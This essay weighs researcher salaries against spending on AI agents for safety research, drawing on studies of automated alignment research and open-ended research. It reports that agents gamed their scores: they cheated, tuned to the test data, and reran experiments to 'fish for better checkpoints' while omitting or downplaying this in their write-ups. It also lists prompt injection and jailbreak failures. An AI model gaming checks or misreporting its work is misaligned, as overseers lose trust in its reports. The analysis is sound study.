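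Most of the benefit from several of these grants came after the money ran out, because the recipients stayed in the field and built organizations. An agent that wrote the same code or the same benchmark would not have founded Eleos AI. This is a serious argument for funding people, but Manifund chose these successes with hindsight, and the grants date from 2023 and 2024, when agents could not have done most of the work. A regrantor with $50,000 today could pay for agents instead.

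The AI Safety Fund called for proposals on set topics, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, and gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants. Some of the projects cannot replace people with compute. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, which requires human participants. The fund will use its remaining money for narrowly defined projects, so future grantees will probably have less freedom than groups with general support to change their plans when a better model comes out.

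### Missing rules for changing a budget

None of this guidance recommends a ratio of compute to salaries. A single ratio would be a poor rule for a field that includes both Redwood's experiments and Forethought's essays, and a funder that published one might push theorists to buy GPUs they don't need. A range for each type of research would be more useful, but funders would first need their grantees to report compute consistently.

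They would also have to separate spending on AI labor from spending on experiments, whereas Open Philanthropy's request grouped API use with cloud computing and human data under research expenses. Foresight's itemized budgets could show the difference if applicants described the purpose of each item.

Coefficient Giving's update and Foresight's call don't explain whether a grantee can move money between salaries and compute once a grant has started. A grantee with general support can usually decide this itself, but one with an agreed project budget may need the funder's permission. Suppose a group wins $600,000 over two years, with $400,000 for one researcher and $200,000 for compute, and the researcher leaves after nine months, which frees $250,000. The director might want to spend that money on agents for six months and then hire again, and would need to know whether the funder allows both.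 Foresight asks for regular updates on the use of funds and may pay for longer projects in stages as they meet their milestones, so its grantees have good reason to ask before moving money.

Two years is a long time to keep such a budget fixed. When Coefficient Giving made its 2025 request, agents still failed at many one-day tasks. A project that started that summer and ran for two years, the longest usual term, would end in the summer of 2027. Its original compute budget would probably have been a guess about how much compute the experiments alone would need.

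Funders also say little about the people needed to supervise AI labor. A grantmaker who approves $500,000 for agents can ask for a price per token, but no agreed figure exists for how many researchers are needed to check the agents' work. If the applicant underestimates that number, the grant pays for drafts and results that nobody has time to read.

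## Can a few researchers with many AI agents outdo a larger team when results can be scored?

A few researchers with many AI agents can outdo a larger team on some tasks. The best evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in 2026. In both, a few researchers set up groups of AI agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs). The agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. A program could grade each result, so the agents didn't have to wait for a person to do it. People worked on the same problems, but under different conditions from the agents.

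### Two researchers, then nine agents

The study published in April is about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. In the experiment, the weak model (the teacher) labels which of two chat replies is better, and is often wrong. The strong model (the student) trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to become more accurate than its teacher.

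In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share it recovered of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. In the example above, a score of 0.23 means the student has 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 means it has 79.4%. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. They ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

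The researchers' week may have cost nearly as much as the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which comes to $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Anthropic's August study. On that estimate, the agents achieved far more for similar money, but they had a head start because the researchers gave them working code for the earlier methods.

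Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. A person could easily have thought of it. The agents' advantage was that they could try many such ideas and follow up on the ones that worked.

The score of 0.97 is probably inflated, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and were therefore tuning their methods to the test data. Results on other data are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a set of math problems and 0.47 on a set of coding problems, still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding.

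### The test on a production model

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the winning method failed outside the lab, and Anthropic's summary also calls this method the most effective.

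In the technical report, however, Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, and they tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences. So the test was one failed attempt with a weaker method, and the 0.97 method might have done better. But Wen and colleagues also found that their agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they worked with, so a group that wants a method it can use elsewhere should expect to pay for tests on other models.

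### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure and assigned a group of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. The agents read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. They then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

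A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, which favors methods that make similar progress on all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions.

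| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it otherwise treats as false when under pressure | 82% | About 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 15% at most |
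| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas collected |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 0%; the only idea closed 23% but was disqualified |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas collected |
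| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas collected |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

These methods carried over to new conditions better than those from April. For each of the ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behavior in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model generates situations that might cause another to misbehave.

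The safer models lost some ability. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the disqualification rule because the tests were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops. A company would want a larger test before using any of these methods in a product.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This result is more encouraging than the failed test on Sonnet 4, but the score covers only ten kinds of failure, and Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

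### What the 28 researchers were asked to do

The human results in the table come from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way they scored the agents' methods.

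The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it, or about 32 agent-hours for a group of five.

But the researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't correct a mistake or build on a partial success. This matters a great deal because the scoring rule gives a good idea zero if it fails on one benchmark or slightly exceeds a limit on lost abilities, even though an afternoon of adjustments might fix either problem. The zeros for reward hacking and social bias are therefore weak evidence of how good the ideas were.

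The agents, by contrast, had well over 100 attempts at most of the failures. With that many attempts, the highest score is partly due to luck. On deception, they took 9.7 hours to beat a human idea that had been tried once, and at that run's average pace they would have tested more than 30 methods by then. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison between people and agents.

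### Why an agent-hour costs $4 in one study and $22 in the other

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. The $4 covers only the agents' use of Claude through the API and leaves out the GPUs, while the $22 figure from April includes both the agents' tokens and the computing for the models they trained. The difference therefore doesn't show that agents have become five times cheaper since April.

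The experiments also affect how many tokens an agent uses per hour. In August, an agent spent much of its time waiting for a 30-minute training run and the evaluation that followed. It also started a new session for each method and carried its notes forward in a file, which avoids paying to process a growing record. An agent that writes code all day could cost far more than $4 an hour, even at the same price per token.

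GPU costs vary even more. In the main August experiments, each method trained on one GPU, so at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, an agent-hour would cost about $6. Chen and colleagues also ran two larger experiments on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each experiment ran 12 agents for seven days, with eight GPUs per agent. If the API bill for each agent was still $4 an hour, an agent-hour would cost about $20, close to the April figure.

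| Illustrative cost per agent-hour | API use | GPUs at $2 an hour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main August experiments, one GPU per agent | $4 | $2 | $6 |
| Larger August experiments, eight GPUs per agent | $4 | $16 | $20 |
| April study, as reported | Included | Included | $22 |

On these assumptions, each of the larger experiments cost about $40,000, not counting the machines that scored the results. The agents working on the 72-billion-parameter model found their best method 80 hours before their run ended. Almost half the money for that run, about $19,000, was spent on 112 further attempts that produced nothing better. A director can't know when progress will stop, but could set a rule for ending a run after a day without improvement.

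Past some point, higher scores may also add little safety. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different points in the ranking. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. They tested only four methods per failure, so the pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to check results with a different kind of test before paying for more agent time.

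### Does it help when people choose the direction?

The two studies seem to disagree about this. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the models with interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second group of nine got no starting points and soon settled on a few similar ideas. It still scored almost three times the human baseline, but the group with starting points improved faster and finished higher.

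In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one of the researchers' ideas to 30 that did not. The two sets reached similar scores.

Part of the explanation is that a general direction leaves an agent more room to experiment than a specific idea does. An agent told to look at how examples are weighted can try dozens of methods, while one given a complete method has to spend its first attempts implementing it. The April team similarly found during development that agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance than with vague directions.

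This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also tested variety directly. On jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas and repeated the experiment seven times. The agents began with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The groups with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

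The type of problem may matter more. The August failures were well known, and the agents could find published remedies in the shared survey. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. A human suggestion adds little when a good starting point is already in the literature. Weak-to-strong supervision had fewer proven answers, so searching in several places had more potential benefit. The August agents also ran on a newer model.

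The August finding has better statistical support, because the April comparison used one group of agents per condition. But a vague direction takes only a few minutes to write, so researchers working on an unfamiliar problem lose little by assigning some. Paying an experienced researcher to spend a day writing a detailed proposal looks like a poor use of money when the agents already have a good survey of the field.

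In both studies, the agents worked with human guidance, as people had already chosen the problem, decided what would count as success and set the rules.

### The work that comes before the first agent-hour

The hourly prices don't include this preparation. Wen and colleagues built three sets of test problems and looked for patterns that would let a model guess the answers. In the coding set, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't score well by noticing which problems were hard. They chose a pair of models with a large enough gap between them, wrote tools for training and scoring, and kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. They also ran many trials to learn how the agents worked best. Among other things, they found that a fixed sequence of steps made the agents less effective because it prevented them from running a small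 test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

Chen and colleagues could use existing benchmarks, but they still had to check each one. For every candidate, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answer key was right and that the benchmark measured the intended behavior. Each of the ten failures needed four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one. If they checked each benchmark separately, they read about 2,000 to 3,000 questions and responses in total, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected.

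At an assumed two minutes each, that is 67 to 100 hours of work, which would cost $10,000 to $15,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. API use for all ten groups of agents would cost at most $9,600 at $4 an hour. Checking the benchmarks may therefore have cost more than the AI labor, and it was only one part of the preparation.

A group can't save much by using fewer benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap there. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The agents had found a way to pass one test without fixing the underlying problem.

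People also have to check the agents' results. In both studies, some agents cheated, and the researchers excluded the cheating they detected. Honest results seem to take less time to review than to produce. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with their own. The August agents helped by writing a short paper on every method before they knew its score, which stopped them from inventing a justification afterward.

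Some of these costs fall when a group reuses the setup. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so another team could study the same failures in a different model without building the setup from scratch. A team working on a new problem would save less, because it would still need a reliable way to score the results.

### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

A larger example comes from software engineering. In 2026, GitHub converted the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks, cost about $120,000 in tokens, and produced more than 800,000 lines of code. Agents wrote most of the code. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the project, while colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that other programs use.

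In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes his estimate that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub sells Copilot, so its account is partly an advertisement, but the saving is large even if he exaggerates. At the invented nonprofit's average cost of $200,000 a year per person, the $120,000 spent on tokens would have paid for about two more people for the same 14.5 weeks, or just over half a year of one person's work. Suppose the old approach needed five people for a year, at a cost of $1 million. Even if half that work would have been enough, it would have cost $500,000, compared with about $176,000 for the tokens and Toub's own 14.5 weeks, plus something for his colleagues' time.

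Automatic tests made much of this possible. The old program already did what the new one had to do, so a test that passed before GitHub replaced a part should still pass afterward. An agent can run the test, read the error message and correct its code without waiting for an engineer. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how GitHub replaced the program in 128 sets of changes while still releasing new versions. Agents rewrote Bun, another large programming tool, in a similar way. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls Bun's existing tests crucial because they could check the new version even though it was written in a different language.

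Nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. The engineers relied on tests for much of it, and a mistake no test covered could have gone unnoticed. For a safety group, the closest match is work such as speeding up an evaluation program or moving it to new hardware, where the old version shows what the right output is. Code for a new experiment has no old version for comparison, so researchers might mistake an error for a discovery.

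### Small teams and larger ones

None of these cases compares a small team using agents with a larger team on equal terms. The 28 researchers each worked alone, without GPUs or scores, and handed in a description. A team of that size would run experiments, discuss the results and probably use agents of its own. GitHub's project needed one lead engineer, but he had colleagues to review the work and a finished program other people had written.

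The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, when a problem has a trustworthy score, a few researchers can use agents to test far more methods than they could on their own, at a price many nonprofits can afford. Two people could not have put in 800 hours in five days. On such problems, a larger staff no longer has much of an advantage in the number of experiments it can run.

A larger staff may still be better at deciding which problems matter and at building tests for them. The studies didn't test the agents on either skill, because people did that work beforehand. They also provide little evidence about open-ended research, where no program can score the results.

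A small group could therefore run out of good tests before it runs out of money. In the invented nonprofit, the vacant post freed $150,000 over nine months, enough for eight projects the size of the April study. The seven remaining researchers would have to prepare a reliable test for each project, roughly one every five weeks, and check the results on top of their other work.

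## Can they do the same in open-ended research?

Much of a safety group's work can't be tested that way, because no program can check whether a question is worth asking, whether an experiment settles it or whether the answer is new. In 2026, two teams gave agents whole research projects of this kind and had people judge the results. The agents handled the engineering well and did poorly at almost everything else.

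### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI asked agents to match a recent advance that they had never seen. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 of compute at $2 per GPU-hour, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

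Sol's method seemed at first to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch's researchers compared the methods at similar training times and left out gains that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method achieved only 2% of SDPO's improvement, according to Owen (2026).

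This task did have a score, but people had to interpret it. When their ideas failed, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

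Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch could test only whether they could use the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, the model still didn't match the original score. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a new idea and carrying out a known one.

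The comparison with SDPO is somewhat hard on the agents, because SDPO was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most ideas that human researchers try would also fall short of it, and no human team got the same assignment and 3,000 GPU-hours. The uneven comparison doesn't excuse the misleading write-ups, which are a bigger problem for a small team because it has fewer people to check them.

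### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question, then asked one of that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the original papers hadn't been published yet, and each reviewer had already spent months on the same question.

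One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is losing accuracy because the data has changed. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 in API credits, GPUs for experiments, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension.

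The engineering went better than expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft, but otherwise left the agents alone. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

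The papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. On the personality question, the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, and it barely justified its choice of training data. Its reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". On the detector question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the agent's substitute detector scored 0.76 on artificial data changes, beating two existing detectors, but only 0.60 on real ones.

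Both agents began with reasonable ideas that resembled the original authors' first ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left.

The agents also received repeated warnings about problems in their papers. Each agent could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and in about 15 rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start over.

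### A larger budget would not have saved the papers

The personality agent used roughly $1,000 of its API credits, just over a third, and the detector agent used roughly $1,200, about 41%. Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged both agents to spend the rest. The researchers doubt that more time would have helped, and expect that it would have produced longer papers with the same flaws.

They also repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the opposite problem. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found real data this time, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper offered nothing new.

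Extra spending did help when it went to extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it acts. In pilot runs without it, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. A group can therefore get better work by paying for more reasoning at each step, but it can't count on the agent to use a bigger budget to improve the project.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon accelerate its own development. They are skeptics, which could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results. Still, the AI made a basic mistake when it concluded from a few failed attempts that something was "impossible", so bias probably doesn't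 explain the low scores.

The choice of model is a more serious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's experiment, they may partly explain the 2%. Models have also improved since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is becoming harder to measure. The gap between models and Epoch's standard for an employee has probably narrowed since the summer, but in November Hong still found both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra below that standard.

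### Errors that nobody notices

Experts found the flaws in both experiments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about flaws that experts would miss. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and people tend to misjudge. One example is judging how well a laboratory honesty test predicts what a more advanced model will do in the world, which researchers can't check by releasing a dangerous model and watching what it does.

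Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents will make errors in this work even if they are not trying to deceive anyone, and that these errors will be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model under study. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully.

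Copies of one model also share blind spots, which makes their work less informative than the same amount of independent work. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the whole risk comes from a single assumption that all ten share, the chance is still 20%, and the last nine studies add no evidence. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and nobody knows exactly where.

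For a small team, ten agents running on the same model are therefore a poor substitute for ten reviewers. A check by another company's model or by a researcher with a different background may catch more mistakes than ten more runs of the first model.

The argument is a limited guide to ordinary budgets because it is mainly about the decision to release an extremely capable AI system, when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Most nonprofit projects have lower stakes, and later research can correct their mistakes. People also share false assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible "aether".

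They also don't measure how much worse the problem is with agents. They do suggest having non-experts and agents work on problems that researchers have already solved but the model has never seen, and varying the team's structure and review method. This experiment would be a much better test of small teams than anything published so far.

### Resolution's answer

Two of the four people who made this argument, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, went on to help found Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation. They still see the same danger, and Resolution plans to reduce it by combining theory with experiments, so that either can expose a false result. Researchers and models would use a theory to make a prediction and then test it. An impressive experiment would need rechecking if it contradicted a good theory, as would an elegant theory that made bad predictions.

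Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research is promising. A reader or a program can check each step of a proof, so part of an open-ended project becomes a task that can be scored. The founders also point to AI's progress in mathematics, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points.

But a correct proof can still be about the wrong thing. Resolution's theories will describe simplified versions of AI systems, so its founders accept that even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. They also think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, so experienced researchers will choose the problems, and models from different companies will check each other's work.

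Irving told 80,000 Hours about another obstacle. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, ran debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one. The judge didn't know the answer. One winning strategy was to make a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. Irving says there is still no good solution. An agent could produce an argument like this by accident, and a second agent might be no better at finding the flaw.

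The founders are unsure whether automation will work in time, even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Resolution expects to start with something like ordinary AI-assisted programming, where people and models take turns, before it attempts fuller automation.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research, a much smaller group, had already tried to automate safety research. It asked donors on Manifund for money to build agents that would take a research plan, read the background literature, write the code, evaluate the results and produce a report. Its founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, were spending about $100 on each research target, not counting GPUs, and expected compute to become their main cost.

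They raised $125,000 from an investor in 2025. They spent more than half of it on compute and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Thibodeau left that October, a second partner left in January 2026, and Mehta continued alone.

Mehta did build a working platform. A user could describe an experiment in plain English, and the software would set up a computer, run the agents and return a report with a record of their work. Mehta also tested the agents on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks. In about a month, with roughly $30,000 of compute, their average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 is the score of METR's reference solution. That is a strong result for one person using Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer a leading model, but RE-Bench is scored automatically.

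A friend who tried the platform in February couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget for the following year, citing too little research experience. By then Mehta had burned out and decided to stop. Although the group existed to automate research, its proposed budget set aside only a quarter of the money, $250,000, for compute. Most of the rest was for three engineers or researchers, several contractors and a half-time operations chief.

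Mehta attributes the failure partly to AI companies and the makers of popular agent software, which shipped equivalent tools faster than an outside group could. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one of Coordinal's early systems unnecessary and later gained most of the features of another. Newer models now match or beat the RE-Bench results. Mehta also blames constant fundraising, a poor fit with both partners, a reluctance to show unfinished work, and trying to run the organization, do the research engineering and build the cloud systems all at once.

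Coordinal spent most of its effort on a product for other researchers, so its experience doesn't show that a small group can't do good research with agents. It is better evidence against building general-purpose tools that AI companies have strong reasons to build themselves. If a group had spent the same $30,000 on agents for its own research question, it would still have the findings when a better agent came out.

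### Which work can a small team take over?

It is hard to find a successful counterpart to Coordinal. No independent safety group of a few people appears to have both published strong open-ended research and reported spending heavily on AI labor. The closest cases are Anthropic's two studies and Mehta's month on RE-Bench, but all three relied on automatic scores. This is only weak evidence that small groups can't do such research with AI labor, since few groups report that spending separately and the largest grants that could pay for it date from 2026.

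It is easier to say which tasks agents can take over than which jobs. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A safety group could make a shorter list like the one below, which is a judgment based on the experiments and cases described so far.

| Work | What agents can take over now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
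| Experiments | Writing, running and debugging the code over several days | Choosing data and a design that answer the question |
| Search for a better method | Trying far more methods than people could | Building a trustworthy score and looking for cheating |
| Literature review | A useful first survey | Judging what is new and important |
| Ideas | Reasonable starting points | Deciding which to pursue and when to give up |
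| Review of drafts | Finding many of the flaws | Recognizing which flaws are fatal |
| Papers | A complete draft | Making the argument clear and the claims honest |
| Running the organization | Some routine office work | Hiring, raising money and working with the users of the research |

The items in the right-hand column limit how small a team can be. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about AI progress as a whole using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time on work that agents can do 100 times faster. A 100-day project would then take 40.6 days, with 40 days for the researchers' work and 0.6 days for the agents'. The team would be about 2.5 times as productive, so four researchers could do about as much as ten did before. If agents could do 90% of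 the work at that speed, the team would be about nine times as productive. Both figures are too high in practice because they leave out the time people spend checking the agents' work.

They also assume that the remaining staff are good at the work left to them. In the invented nonprofit, the director left a researcher's post empty and spent the money on agents. That is a reasonable trade if the researcher mainly wrote code and ran experiments for colleagues. But if the researcher was the one who could tell when a project was failing, the agents would keep working on it and nobody would stop them.

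## How can an organization compare one more hire with a larger AI budget?

A budget is well divided when an extra dollar would produce the same research value whether it went to salaries or to AI labor. If another $10,000 of AI labor would produce more useful research than another $10,000 of salary, the director should move money to AI labor until the returns are equal. Past returns can be a poor guide to the value of additional spending. Researchers usually give agents the most suitable tasks first, so a group that has gotten good value from its agents so far may still get little from spending more on them.

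When either a person or an AI agent could do the work, a director can compare the cost of each. This doesn't require putting a dollar value on the research result, which nobody can do reliably.

### The price of a replaced hour

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *c* is the price of an agent-hour.
- *w* is the full cost of a researcher per hour.
- *r* is the review time, in human hours, that each agent-hour needs.
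- *q* is the number of human research hours that an agent-hour replaces after failed work is counted.

If agents run for 100 hours and their only usable output is three results that would have taken a researcher 25 hours in total, then *q* is 25/100, or 0.25.

Each agent-hour costs *c* plus the review time, which is *r* × *w*. Since it replaces only *q* hours of human work, one replaced hour costs:

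(*c* + *r* × *w*) / *q*

AI labor is cheaper than a hire when replacing one human hour costs less than *w*. Anthropic's two studies give costs of $22 per agent-hour and $150 per researcher-hour. If *r* is 0.1 (six minutes of review per agent-hour), each agent-hour costs $22 plus $15 for review, or $37. If *q* is 0.25, replacing one human hour takes four agent-hours and costs $148, which is about break-even.

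Compute makes up $88 of that $148, and review makes up the other $60. At the lower price of $4 per agent-hour, the total drops to $76. It would be $60 even if tokens were free, because someone has to direct and check the work.

The same condition requires *q* to be greater than *r* + *c*/*w*, which is just under 0.25 in the example. If *q* is smaller than *r*, people spend more time on the agents than the agents save, and even free AI labor is a loss.

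The next table varies both assumptions, with *w* at $150. Each cell gives the cost of a replaced hour, first at $22 per agent-hour and then at $4.

| Review per agent-hour | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes (*r* = 0.05) | $295 / $115 | $118 / $46 | $59 / $23 | $30 / $12 |
| 6 minutes (*r* = 0.1) | $370 / $190 | $148 / $76 | $74 / $38 | $37 / $19 |
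| 12 minutes (*r* = 0.2) | $520 / $340 | $208 / $136 | $104 / $68 | $52 / $34 |
| 24 minutes (*r* = 0.4) | $820 / $640 | $328 / $256 | $164 / $128 | $82 / $64 |

Hiring is the better choice wherever the figure is above $150. The price of an agent-hour changes the answer in only three of the 16 cells, even though one price is more than five times the other. In the other 13, the answer depends on how much review the work needs and how much of it is usable.

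Preparation counts as review time too. If a researcher spends 80 hours building a reliable test for a project of 800 agent-hours, that adds 0.1 to *r* and raises the figure in the example from $148 to $208. The same 80 hours add only 0.01 if the project takes 8,000 agent-hours. A test the group can reuse is therefore worth much more than one for a single project.

Average costs can mislead a director deciding whether to expand. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for the first 4,000 agent-hours, 0.25 for the next 4,000, and 0.1 for the last 4,000. At $22 and six minutes of review per agent-hour, each replaced hour costs about $131 on average, which looks better than a hire. But the last 4,000 agent-hours cost $370 for each hour they replace, so the group should have spent that money on a person.

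### How much one reviewer can oversee

A researcher who only directs and checks agents might have 1,600 hours a year to do so. If supervising each agent-hour takes six minutes, that time covers 16,000 agent-hours, which is fewer than two agents running day and night. At $22 per agent-hour, the agents cost $352,000 and replace 4,000 hours of human work, or 2.5 FTE.

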